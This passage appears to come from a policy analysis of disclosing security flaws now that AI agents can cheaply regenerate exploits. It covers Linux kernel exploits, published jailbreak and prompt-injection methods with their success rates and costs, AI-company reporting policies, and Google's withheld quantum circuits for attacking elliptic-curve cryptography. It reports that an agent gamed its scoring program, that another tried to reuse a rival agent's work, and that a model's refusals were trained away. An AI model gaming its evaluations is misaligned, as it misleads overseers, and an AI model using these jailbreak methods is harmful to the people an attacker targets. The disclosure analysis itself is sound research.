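Kim wrote only that the third party had "independently published the exploit", as quoted in The Record. That evening, a researcher known as SiCk gave a fuller account on the oss-security mailing list. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026), SiCk explains that Brad Spengler, a Linux security specialist, had publicly described the new fix as belonging to the same class as Copy Fail. SiCk read the fix, recognised the flaw and built an exploit from it. SiCk denied any contact with people who knew about the embargo, and apologised to Kim.

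So if SiCk was the third party Kim meant, the exploit came from a public change rather than a leak or an independent discovery. SiCk says only that "at least one" of the exploits in circulation came from such a change. But Help Net Security reports that the third party's exploit covered one of the two flaws, and SiCk's covered the one whose fix was already in the public code, which makes another source unlikely. Tom's Hardware reports that people generally assume the finders of Copy Fail and Dirty Frag gave so little notice because attackers already had the exploits, but the messages on oss-security give a different reason for Dirty Frag.

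Dirty Frag is therefore no evidence of how fast people rediscover flaws without help, but it does show that a fix can lead to an exploit within two days. James (2026), a developer of the Gentoo distribution, called this an important lesson in a reply to SiCk. SiCk doesn't mention AI, and a skilled person could have done the work without it. Copy Fail probably helped too, because people who had studied it knew what a fix for a similar flaw would look like.

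Later variants were harder to trace. A group called V12 published exploits for some of them in mid-May, but a 21 May message on the oss-security mailing list (Openwall, 2026) suggests that one supposed rediscovery may have come from another researcher's public post, which included an exploit. The sender had asked V12 about this and received no answer.

The Dirty Frag embargo kept an explanation and an exploit private after the patches were already public. The distributions' list allows this because the first public posting of a change often reveals little or nothing about why it matters for security, according to Openwall's record of past embargoes. Until recently this was reasonable, since few attackers had time to study every change to a large program.

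Agents could make such a search affordable. Linux takes in roughly 200 changes a day. A failed attempt by Pu and colleagues' agent cost about $6, so trying to build a trigger from every change would cost around $1,200 a day. An attacker could spend less by having a cheaper model discard the obviously harmless changes first. Pu and colleagues told their agent that each change fixed a real flaw, so it might do worse on a mixture of fixes and ordinary changes. But a crash would show the attacker which attempts had worked, so nobody would have to read the rest.

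### When a summary is safe to share

People who publish only a summary of an attack method assume that attackers will still have to do most of the work. That depends on how much the summary narrows the attackers' search and what else they can already see.

Suppose Snapbarn has 2,000 source files, an agent needs $1 to examine each one, and it has a 50% chance of noticing the flaw each time it reads the right file. An attacker with no hint will spend about $3,000 on average to find the flaw. If a notice reveals that the flaw is in the upload code, which takes up 20 files, the average cost drops to about $30. A criminal group that expects to take over thousands of websites can afford either amount. The hint mainly saves such a group time, and it saves less money as agents become cheaper.

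But attackers also have to decide which program to search. At these prices, a single pass over 1,000 programs of Snapbarn's size would cost $2 million. Hearing that Snapbarn has a serious flaw could therefore help an attacker more than learning which file contains it. Willis argues that announcing a flaw's existence gives attackers almost no help. That argument holds for browsers and operating systems, which capable attackers search constantly anyway, but it is weaker for a small library like cohttp, where the announcement may be the only reason anyone looks.

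Once a fix is public, a summary of the vulnerability helps defenders more than attackers. An administrator with dozens of updates to install needs to know which one is urgent. An attacker with a capable agent can work from the patch, and the newest models appear to gain little from also having a description. Publishing a fix quietly and explaining it weeks later therefore protects users only if attackers don't notice the fix. When a project develops its software in public, the embargo effectively ends when the fix first appears in public, even if the finder and maintainers agreed on a later date.

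The Linux kernel's new rule that the message accompanying a fix must not explain how to exploit the flaw removes only part of the help these messages give attackers. In Pu and colleagues' sample of 100 messages, eight gave steps for triggering the flaw. Another 79 only acknowledged that there was one, and removing those 79 messages lowered the agent's success rate from 56 to 37 per cent. Hiding the security problem completely would slow attackers more, but the distributions that have to pass the fix on to users might also miss it.

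Keeping the exploit private still has some value for a memory error like Snapbarn's, because agents trigger far more of these flaws than they can turn into working attacks. But the tests limited each attempt to two hours or about 1,000 model calls, and an attacker with a valuable target could exceed those limits. Triggering a flaw like cohttp's is already an attack, so there is little left to withhold once people know where the flaw is and what type it is.

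The hardest case is a warning that has to go out before the fix. Advising gallery owners to refuse oversized pictures, for example, would cut an attacker's search from 2,000 files to the few that handle picture sizes. The warning is worth giving if enough owners will act on it before somebody finishes that shorter search.

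## Attacks on language models: what agents regenerate and what researchers publish

Someone who wants to jailbreak a language model can start from published attack algorithms, many of which work on several models, whereas an attacker who wants to take over a Snapbarn gallery needs a flaw in Snapbarn. One large family of these algorithms descends from GCG, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG automatically searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. *Claudini* (2026), a study of agents that write attack algorithms, counts more than 30 descendants of GCG. Zou and colleagues also released 520 harmful requests for testing, which *ADVERSA* later used, with other public collections, to train a model that writes jailbreaks.

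This literature gives agents a starting point, as a patch or a hint does in software. Each new paper could therefore make the next attack easier to produce, but if dozens of similar papers are already public, one more may add almost nothing.

### Improving on 33 published methods

The main experiments in *Claudini* used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent. The researchers gave it working versions of 33 published methods, their scores, and a program that tested new methods within a fixed computing budget. The agent wrote a method, tested it, read the result and tried again, and it could build on its earlier attempts.

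The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that companies can use to filter out dangerous requests. On 40 requests that the agent had not seen, the best published method got past the filter 48 per cent of the time. In two separate runs of 100 attempts each, the agent produced methods that succeeded 75 and 80 per cent of the time. Each of these figures is for the version in its run that did best on those 40 requests, so luck probably raised them a little, and it probably raised the figure for the best published method too.

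The second run had no access to the first run's work and arrived at a different method. One run combined parts of two published attacks. The other built on a third published attack and added a much older search technique from outside the field. If the first method had been kept secret, an attacker would not have needed to rediscover it, only to find another that worked about as well. Studies of duplicate bug reports count how often two searchers find the same thing. For attack algorithms, that count misses substitutes like these, so it underestimates how quickly secrecy stops protecting people.

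The computing required is modest. The researchers allowed 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations for each attack on the filter, or about 17 minutes on a chip that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Supervision may be scarcer. Late in the first run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to game the scoring program. Its score on the training request improved, but the resulting methods did no better on new requests. Anyone who wants to regenerate an attack this way has to be able to notice such gaming.

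### With and without the library

The experiment most relevant to disclosure compared agents that had the whole library of 33 methods with agents that had only GCG. Both groups had internet access. The task was to make a small open-weight model produce a random piece of text. The error score measures how unlikely the model still is to produce that text, so lower is better.

| Agent | Best error score with the library | Best error score starting from GCG |
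|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

Because the score is a logarithm, adding 2 to it makes the wanted text at least seven times less likely, and adding 5 makes it at least 140 times less likely.

Published work clearly helped both agents, and GPT-5.5 was useful only with it. Automatic tuning improved the score of the strongest older method from 3.78 to 1.70. Starting from GCG alone, GPT-5.5 did worse than someone who downloaded that method and kept its original settings. With the library, it beat even the tuned version. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", with an agent in place of the attacker, because GPT-5.5 could use the knowledge but could not produce it. Claude depended less on the library, and still beat the strongest older method at its original settings when starting from GCG.

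The experiment removed 32 methods at once, so it doesn't show that withholding one more paper would have held either agent back. If all 32 had contributed equally, losing one would have raised Claude's score by about 0.06 and GPT-5.5's by about 0.16. But their contributions were almost certainly unequal, because the agents' best methods drew mainly on a few of the older ones. Losing one of those central methods might have set the agents back a good deal, even though losing an obscure variant would have made no difference.

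The two runs against OpenAI's filter are better evidence on this point. They reached similar success rates using techniques from different papers, so if one of those papers had never come out, the other approach would still have been available. This suggests that leaving one variant unpublished makes little difference once many others are public.

The evidence so far shows that agents can replace the thirty-first paper in a family, but nobody has shown that they could have replaced the first. Both routes go back to GCG, and *Claudini* reports that the agents mostly recombined and tuned existing methods, with few ideas of their own. The researchers suspect that this was partly because their set-up only let the agents test complete methods, not half-formed ideas, and they regard the results as a lower bound.

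The comparison also has flaws that push in different directions. Claude found another published method online, so 2.12 is not the score of an agent cut off from the literature, and published work is probably worth more than the table suggests. But the library consisted of working code with test results, so some of its benefit was saved programming rather than knowledge that only a paper could supply. GPT-5.5 also noticed that Claude was running on the same machines and tried to build on Claude's solutions. The researchers then stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. Measuring what a particular paper adds would require testing whether public agents can reproduce its result without it.

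### Models that attackers can reach only through an interface

The attacks in *Claudini* need access to the target model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret, so an outsider can only send text and read the reply.

Agents can also improve attacks with only ordinary paid access to the models. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), an agent repeatedly rewrote a program that generates jailbreaks. It produced two sets of 200 jailbreaks in about 15 hours for $116. On models not used in the search, one set succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the strongest existing public set.

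Gautam and colleagues gave the agent nine familiar techniques to start with and varied how much it could change. Its average success rate against GPT-4.1 in the later rounds was 46 per cent when it could adjust only numerical settings, 64 per cent when it could also add techniques described in words, and 79 per cent when it could rewrite the whole program. The published starting material was the same each time, so the 33-point difference came from the agent's own work. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones refuse more reliably, but the result shows that a short list of well-known techniques can be enough to start from.

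*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation closer to that of someone who reads a paper that withholds its prompts. The researchers had agents attack coding assistants, which can change files and run commands. The attacking agents knew the task and the harmful goal but could not see the model's weights or the attacks published with the test sets. They did have a public collection of examples for one type of attack. After at most 100 trial attacks in each setting, they had one try at each new case. Even without seeing the published attacks, they did better than replays of them on two of the three test sets and about as well on the third.

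### From a paper to a working attack

Attackers who want a particular published method can have agents rebuild it. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents the papers describing 30 attacks, along with the original code where it existed. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average. The rebuilt versions succeeded about as often as the papers reported, with an average difference of 0.3 percentage points, although individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the reported rate to 20 points above it.

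For eight of the attacks, the agents had only the text of the paper. The papers reported an average success rate of 90 per cent for these attacks, and the rebuilt versions achieved 86 per cent. By this measure, not releasing the code lowered an attacker's success rate by about four percentage points and delayed the attacker by about half an hour.

A more direct comparison suggests that the code is more valuable. Fang, Zheng and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the text alone and once from the text and code together. The average success rate was 66.5 per cent without the code and 86.3 per cent with it. They chose some of the five because those attacks had gained most in the main experiment, which probably exaggerates the difference. The benefit ranged from 5 percentage points for a simple template to 49 for a complicated method. Withholding code therefore gives some protection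 against complicated attacks, but almost none against those that amount to a paragraph of instructions.

Most researchers who hold something back withhold more than code. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on partial publication in *Paper2Skill*. They gave an automated system different parts of nine jailbreak papers and tested the resulting attacks on GPT-4o.

| What the system received | Attacks that succeeded |
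|---|---|
| Excerpts from the beginning, middle and end | 60.6% |
| A structured summary of those excerpts | 53.9% |
| One paragraph on the method, chosen for its content | 42.8% |
| The opening pages, up to the same length as the excerpts | 33.3% |
| One background paragraph | 32.2% |

Attacks built from the summary succeeded almost nine tenths as often as those built from the excerpts, which suggests that it is hard to publish a clear account of a method without giving the method away. The background paragraph should contain little of the method, yet a third of the attacks built from it worked. The model that wrote the attacks may already have been able to write jailbreaks without the paper, or GPT-4o may be easy to jailbreak. None of the 12 conditions left the paper out, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the details that a cautious author might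 remove accounted for at most about half of the success.

Wu and colleagues used about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge, to turn a paper into a reusable attack method. Adapting the method to a single harmful request took another 70,000 on average. At $10 per million tokens, the method would cost 33 cents and each request 70 cents. An author who withheld a ready-made version of the method would therefore add only 33 cents to an attacker's costs.

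### Partial fixes, transfer and models that nobody can recall

A patch can permanently end the danger from the Snapbarn picture. Developers of language models can usually make a jailbreak less reliable, but variations of it may still work.

The developers of Meta-SecAlign-70B trained it to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. The agents in *Claudini* developed attack methods on three smaller, unrelated models, and the best one succeeded in all 50 tests against Meta-SecAlign-70B. The best older method, after tuning, succeeded in 82 per cent. Repairs that address the cause of an attack work better than general filters but are still incomplete. When Mao and colleagues removed the conditions that had made their attacks possible, the success rate on one test set fell by 41 percentage points, but not to zero.

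Publishing an attack once a fix is out, as people do with software, gives up most of the benefit of secrecy when the fix is partial and rediscovery is slow, but only a little when rediscovery is fast. Suppose a company introduces a fix on day 30 that halves the harm a jailbreak does, and retires the model after a year. If attackers would take ten years on average to find the jailbreak themselves, keeping it secret for the whole year averts about 189 days' worth of harm at the pre-fix rate, 159 of them after the fix. If attackers would take 30 days on average, secrecy averts about 24 days' worth, fewer than six of them after the fix.

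A jailbreak also rarely affects only one product. Wu and colleagues tried attacks from 30 papers on three recent models and succeeded 91 per cent of the time with DeepSeek V4 Pro, 31 per cent with GPT-5.5 and 11 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8. Single attacks transfer just as unevenly. One that Fang, Zheng and colleagues rebuilt never worked on one model and always worked on another. GPT-OSS-120B resisted their attacks best, with an average success rate of 9 per cent, but one attack succeeded against it 82 per cent of the time. An author who tests a method on two or three models therefore has little idea which others are vulnerable, and the only company to respond to the author's report may be the one with the best defences.

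The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. If OpenAI releases a better version of its filter, some people may keep using the old one, so $T$, the day by which everyone is safe in the earlier model, may never arrive. An attacker can also download the filter, prepare an attack on that private copy and use the attack against any company that runs the same version.

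But anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals, so people who want harmful text from an open-weight model don't necessarily need a jailbreak. *ADVERSA* did this to a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, in about ten hours on one processor, because off-the-shelf models kept refusing to write attacks. Keeping jailbreaks for open-weight models secret therefore mostly protects companies that have built services on those models.

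### What researchers release

Researchers disagree about how much to publish, and practice has varied for years. Of the papers that Fang, Zheng and colleagues drew on, nine of the ten from 2023 and 2024 had released usable code, compared with ten of the 16 from 2025. The fall may reflect more caution, but the samples are small, and some authors may just not have tidied up their code.

Two more works from 2026 are at opposite ends of the range in how much they disclose. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which relates the language of jailbreaks to research on coercive control, prints the full text of one jailbreak. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report how well eight open-weight models resist known jailbreaks, but don't say which jailbreaks they used. The organisation MLCommons runs shared tests of AI systems.

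| Work | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| *Claudini* | All the attack methods that the agents found, and the evaluation code | Nothing |
| Gautam and colleagues | An example of each new technique, with code and both sets of jailbreaks to follow | Nothing permanently |
| *Blind Compliance* | The jailbreak's text and its creator's name | Nothing |
| *ADVERSA* | The types of attack, the code and the model that writes attacks | The prompts, and two of the five harmful goals |
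| Maple and colleagues | Types of attack, scoring rules, error rates and overall grades | The choice of attacks, prompts, code and detailed results for each model |

Both works that withhold material offer it to selected people. Researchers can request the full *ADVERSA* material from its author. MLCommons reserves its records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and one of its member organisations has already reviewed the attack code.

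Maple and colleagues have the most developed rules. They treat every release as irreversible and judge it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. They consider how severe and widespread that harm could be, whether the information has lawful uses, and whether attackers mainly lack knowledge or materials. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models. They gave child sexual exploitation equal scrutiny, but MLCommons expects to publish results for each model in later versions because child-safety experts said these would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

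These rules separate the attack from the results of using it. An attacker can use a table of which models give dangerous answers about weapons to choose a target, even if the table contains no jailbreak. Publishing such a table resembles announcing that a small program has a serious flaw without describing the flaw.

### Companies that don't accept jailbreak reports

Coordinated disclosure depends on telling the vendor first, but many AI companies offer no way to report a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36 per cent had no reporting channel, and only 18 per cent mentioned risks specific to AI. Among companies that develop their own large models, only 8 per cent had no channel.

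A reporting channel doesn't necessarily accept jailbreaks. Only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks treated them as eligible vulnerabilities, while ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection accepted it. Every company that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Companies were willing to accept reports of familiar kinds of harm, such as a customer's data leaking, even when the cause was new.

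The companies' reasons help explain why jailbreaks fit the old arrangements so poorly. OpenAI said in its policy that such problems "cannot be fixed directly". Google said that complete prevention might be infeasible and that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who carries it out. Google's second point is true in a narrow sense, but Google leaves out the people that user might go on to harm. The victims of ordinary software flaws are usually the vendor's customers, who can complain or leave. A person who receives a fraudulent email written with a jailbroken model may have no connection with the company that runs the model, so the company has less commercial reason to act.

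Eight companies, including OpenAI, offered a separate form or address for reporting AI problems, without a reward. Anthropic expanded its bounty programme to cover jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67 per cent promised researchers some protection from legal action, compared with 18 per cent of the rest. Piao and colleagues collected these policies up to August 2025, when companies were changing them quickly, so the numbers have probably improved.

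Many companies build products on a model that another company supplies, so they can't retrain it even if they are willing to act on a report. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies either pass reports on to the supplier or state publicly whose model they use. They also cite other researchers' calls for a standard format for reports, legal protection for the people who send them, and a system for relaying them to every affected company.

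An embargo usually ends with a fix, and a 90-day deadline works because the vendor wants to release one by then. If the vendor has already refused to treat the report as a vulnerability, the author has no fix to wait for. This may be why some researchers skip the embargo, though *ADVERSA* skipped it because its methods were already known.

### Do the reasons for withholding still hold?

*ADVERSA* withholds its exact prompts on the grounds that they could help attackers and would add little to research, but it releases the model that wrote them. This argument is considerably weaker when the prompts are easy to regenerate. The whole experiment took 65 minutes on four high-end processors and consisted of 15 conversations with leading models. Four of the conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them on the first message. Anyone with similar equipment and the released model could probably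 produce equivalent prompts in an afternoon.

The prompts would still help people who can only copy and paste. Happe and colleagues argue that research that only makes attacks cheaper can be alarming even if it contains no new idea, because attackers and defenders have such unequal resources. A ready-made prompt costs an attacker nothing. But a company can easily block it once it is public, so withholding it protects against the least capable attackers, and only for as long as the exact wording would have kept working.

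The researchers who withheld their cipher-based jailbreaks because such attacks are hard to fix had a better argument in principle. But without a fix, secrecy helps only if rediscovery is slow, and an attack that is hard to fix can still be quick to rediscover. An author who relies on this argument should therefore have some evidence about how soon agents would find an equivalent attack.

Maple and colleagues don't want to make attacks easier, but all 12 of theirs came from published papers, practitioners' reports and suggestions from the community. If an agent takes half an hour to rebuild each one, it could rebuild them all in about six hours. The main extra work their secrecy creates for attackers is choosing which 12 to try.

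MLCommons's other reasons don't depend on attackers, and would hold even if every jailbreak were already public. If the prompts were public, developers could train models to refuse those specific prompts, and the grades would rise without the models becoming safer. Cheap agents make that more likely, since they can tune a model to a known test as easily as they can tune an attack. MLCommons also withholds detailed results for each model because its automated judges still make too many mistakes for it to state a margin of error.

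The usual arguments for publishing need the same scrutiny. *Blind Compliance* prints its jailbreak partly because jailbreaks already circulate freely among the people who use them, which is hard to dispute for a text that its own creator has publicised. *Claudini* goes further and says that silence "only helps the attackers who would find them anyway", but its own results contradict the word "only". GPT-5.5 didn't find comparable methods without the library, so an attacker who depended on that model would have gained a great deal from publication. The researchers also note that their attacks require a model's weights and are not a dramatic advance on earlier ones, and these are better reasons to think the release did little harm.

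It may also have done less good than they hope. They recommend that anyone proposing a new defence first let an agent try to break it. A defender doing so needs the search harness and a stock of older methods far more than the particular attacks that one agent found in March or April. When agents can regenerate attacks cheaply, withholding one more variant hardly hinders either attackers or well-equipped defenders.

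Secrecy about a new kind of attack could last much longer, because no agent in these experiments invented a family of attacks as GCG's creators did. But defenders would also be slow to discover it, and they can't test their models against a weakness they don't know about.

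## Attack methods withheld in cryptography

In March 2026, Google's quantum computing team withheld an attack method. The method was harder to rediscover because it belonged to a small specialist field and nobody had published anything as efficient, but an outsider published an equivalent 63 days later.

The target was elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and Ethereum payments, web traffic and software updates. A user's private key is a secret number, $k$. The public key is the point reached by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself $k$ times. Ordinary computers cannot feasibly recover $k$ from the public key, but a large enough quantum computer could do so with Shor's algorithm, published in 1994. No such machine exists yet, so researchers estimate how large it would have to be. They mainly count logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and Toffoli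 gates, the operations that take up most of the running time.

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate that a quantum computer could derive a private key from its public key using no more than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The fastest earlier design needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. Under their hardware assumptions, a machine with half a million physical qubits could find the private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief could sometimes redirect a payment before it was recorded.

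The paper gave these costs but left out the circuits, the exact sequences of operations that achieve them.

### Google's reasons

The same team had published in full its circuits for attacking RSA, another widely used system. Babbush and colleagues argue that quantum computing has now advanced enough for researchers to stop publishing such details. Part of their justification is that disclosure rules already allow longer embargoes for flaws that are hard to fix.

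Craig Gidney found the improvement around mid-2025 and planned to publish it as usual, but met objections. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) puts the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within years at between 10 and 50 per cent. If one came that soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their cryptography in time, and published circuits could help attackers more than defenders.

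Withholding the computing resources needed for the attack would also have been risky, because people who overestimate them may put off the change. Publishing the figures without evidence was a problem too, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence and an unfounded alarm can do damage. Google compromised by publishing the figures with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone has something with stated properties without revealing it.

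### How the proof works

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains zero-knowledge proofs with a program that adds two secret numbers. Whoever runs the program can publish a proof that it finished and produced 5. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google's secret input was a circuit, and its program did four things:

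1. It computed a fingerprint of the circuit and made this public, as a hash commitment to the exact version tested.
2. It used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test inputs.
3. It simulated the circuit on every input, checked the answers and counted the qubits and gates.
4. It stopped with an error unless every answer was right and the counts were within the stated limits.

The second step prevents Google from choosing easy tests, because any change to the circuit also changes the inputs. If a circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing all the tests would be at most

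$$0.99^{9024} \approx 2^{-130}.$$

Google did not have to prove that the circuit is correct on every input, because errors on 1 per cent of inputs make Shor's algorithm fail at most 1 per cent of the time.

The proof covers much less than the headline figures. It concerns a circuit that adds two points once, with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates in the version that saves qubits. The full attack uses 28 such additions, each with three table look-ups that cost $2^{16}$ gates apiece, which gives

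$$28 \times (2{,}700{,}000 + 3 \times 2^{16}) \approx 81 \text{ million}.$$

This is within the limit of 90 million, but going from one addition to the whole attack relies on published theory. The estimates of nine minutes and half a million physical qubits depend on hardware assumptions that the proof does not test.

### A forged proof

In April, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof that appeared to beat both of Google's circuits. Its circuit supposedly needed 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's original verification code accepted the proof.

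The forgery exploited two bugs in the checking program. The program did not reject invalid operation codes, some of which made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also let an operation use the same qubit as input and output, which erased the qubit's contents. Real quantum circuits can't do this because their operations must be reversible. The forged circuit actually used about six million Toffoli gates and would not have worked on a quantum computer.

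Babbush and colleagues issued a corrected version on 15 April, and Trail of Bits says the bugs did not affect their scientific claims. But the original proof could not rule out a forgery, so for two weeks its readers were in effect relying on Google's reputation. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published the checking program with good documentation. Google could withhold the circuit and still let outsiders test the proof, which would have been worth little if they could not test it.

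Trail of Bits also worked out roughly where the secret improvement had to be. Earlier designs of one common type needed an extra qubit for each of about 512 steps in a division, and a circuit of that type would have had to avoid those extra qubits to reach Google's totals.

### A reconstruction from earlier papers

On 1 June, the French researcher Schrottenloher (2026) described circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* that use about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's but 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher also released the code.

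The step that takes the most computation in adding two points is a division. The circuit performs it with a version of Euclid's method for finding common divisors that repeatedly halves, swaps and subtracts two numbers. Because a quantum circuit has to be reversible, it can't simply discard intermediate results, and earlier designs had to keep several large numbers in memory. Schrottenloher's circuit first runs Euclid's method and records only which choice it made at each step, then replays this record to build the answer. Separating the two stages reduces memory use and avoids several multiplications.

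Schrottenloher took the idea from a late-2025 paper by Gidney and other Google researchers on a different quantum algorithm that also needs efficient multiplication. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could uncover the secret by reading its earlier papers and putting "two and two together", and did not expect the secret to last the year. Google had already published the main component of the combination when it withheld the combination itself.

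Schrottenloher published in full so that others could reproduce the result, and did not address Google's arguments about misuse. Google's proof covered only Bitcoin's curve, but the paper also gives the computing resources needed to attack other curves. Other organisations can use those figures when planning to replace their cryptography.

The 63 days of secrecy prevented no thefts, since nobody has a machine that could run the circuits. Secrecy could prevent thefts only if it lasted until such a machine exists. Babbush and Neven mention that Google aims to finish replacing its own vulnerable cryptography in 2029. Even if outsiders needed a year on average to rediscover the method, its chance of staying secret until the start of 2029 would be about 6 per cent under the exponential model.

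### The agents' part in ECDSA.Fail

On 30 May, two days before Schrottenloher's paper, the company Eigen Labs opened a public contest to design a more efficient circuit for adding points. More than a hundred people took part over eight weeks, many using AI agents. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. One co-author, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, had also co-written Google's paper.

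In the contest, a circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its average number of Toffoli gates, a rough measure of a machine's size times its running time. The starting circuit scored 10.75 billion. By 26 July the best entry had scored 1.496 billion, 86.1 per cent lower, and later entries reached 1.259 billion.

| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
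| Google, fewest gates (30 March, withheld) | 1,425 | 2.10 million | 2.99 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates (1 June) | 1,446 | 1.86 million | 2.70 billion |
| ECDSA.Fail, best entry by 26 July | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion |
| The same entry, adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.68 million | 1.96 billion |

The best entry scored less than half of Google's figure (lower is better), but its task was easier because the contest supplied one of the two points as ordinary data, while Google's circuit has to accept that point in a quantum state. Adapting the entry to do the same raised its score, as the last row shows. The adapted score is still about a third lower than Google's, even though it includes the table look-ups and Google's does not. Google published upper limits, so its actual circuits may be slightly better than the table suggests.

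These results do not show that agents regenerated Google's secret. Long and colleagues found no sign that any agent had independently applied the record-and-replay idea to this problem, and entries using it appeared only after Schrottenloher had published. By the figures in the table, copying Schrottenloher's circuit would have cut the starting score by about 75 per cent. People and agents together then removed a little under half of the remaining score.

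Agents wrote and tested many of these later improvements, while people mostly chose the direction and supplied the larger design ideas. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) caution in a companion paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, that the contest record "does not isolate an agent advantage". Participants chose their own tools and budgets, many attempts stayed private, and no comparable group worked without agents.

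The agents' failure to find the central idea is also weak evidence. They had two days before Schrottenloher published it, and at that point few people had joined and nobody had built good tools for searching the literature. The contest shows how quickly a method can improve once its central idea is public, as happened with jailbreak algorithms.

### Gidney's objections and the case for the defence

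Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and concluded, "We should just publish openly." Gidney based this on the leak from earlier papers and three other reasons to expect proofs of this kind to fail.

One argument against withholding an attack method is that secrecy attracts attention. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thinks publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. ECDSA.Fail was a direct result of Google's paper, which withheld its circuits. A defender of withholding could reply that the threat to Bitcoin would have attracted people anyway, and that they would have started from Google's finished circuits if Google had published them.

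The dates give Gidney some support. Nobody published an equivalent in the roughly nine months between the discovery and the announcement, and then somebody did within 63 days of the announcement. But the main ingredient had been public only since late 2025. Han Luo and colleagues also released a new design for the division step days after Google's announcement, too soon for the announcement to have prompted it, so other people were clearly already working on the problem.

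Gidney also argues that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find. George Dantzig, as a student, solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. But open publication reveals the solution as well as the fact that it exists, so this is an argument for silence or a vaguer announcement. Google could have proved a looser limit, such as 1,800 qubits, which would have given rivals a less exact target. That would also have led defenders to overestimate their safety, which Google was trying to avoid.

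The last objection is that a proof shows criminals or governments whom to coerce. Gidney thinks it would be idiotic to publish one if quantum computers could already run the attack and only the author knew how. A defender of publishing proofs could answer that nobody is in that position yet, and that a proof can be published anonymously. Anonymity suits zero-knowledge proofs in principle, because readers are supposed to trust the mathematics and not the author. After the forgery in April, though, readers would have good reason to doubt an anonymous proof until several independent teams had examined the checking program.

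These answers make a reasonable case that withholding the circuits was no worse for security than publishing them, but they don't show that withholding them achieved much. Gidney's remark that secrets are "contagious" is harder to answer, because circuits for many purposes share the same adders and multipliers. To keep this secret, Google would also have had to withhold the 2025 paper, whose method has uses outside code-breaking. Withholding more would protect the secret for longer, but it would also slow useful research more.

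Open publication also lets other researchers build on a method, as Trail of Bits points out. Schrottenloher's paper led to better estimates within weeks. For an attack that nobody can carry out yet, better estimates mainly help the people deciding how soon to replace their cryptography.

### The comparison with fission research

When Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, heard about Google's plan in advance, he thought of nuclear physics. Physicists published openly on fission in 1939, but in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need and did not publish the answer. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson wonders whether quantum computing will soon reach the same point.

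The cryptography and security experts whom Aaronson most respects rejected the comparison. They said their field had decades of experience with such decisions and the answer was to publish. They thought it might even be necessary to frighten people who still relied on vulnerable systems.

Frisch and Peierls withheld the amount of uranium a bomb would need, which showed that one might be practical, whereas Google published its equivalent estimate and withheld the engineering. Google published the estimate because defenders could act on it by moving to new ciphers. Publishing the amount of uranium would have given nobody a defence against the bomb. If the analogy holds, it is an argument for withholding the estimate too, which Google had good reasons not to do.

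Aaronson doubted that the secret would last, because other groups now knew that a smaller circuit existed. One reader of the post recalled a 2017 attack that its discoverers announced without giving the details. Someone else worked out the details within a week, long before capable AI agents existed.

### HAWK

Anthropic published everything about a flaw in HAWK that had an immediate remedy. HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It had reached the third round of a competition run by the US standards agency NIST, but nobody was using it yet. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found and checked a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 at the company's prices for using the model. The researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in this kind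 of cryptography and mostly gave project management advice.

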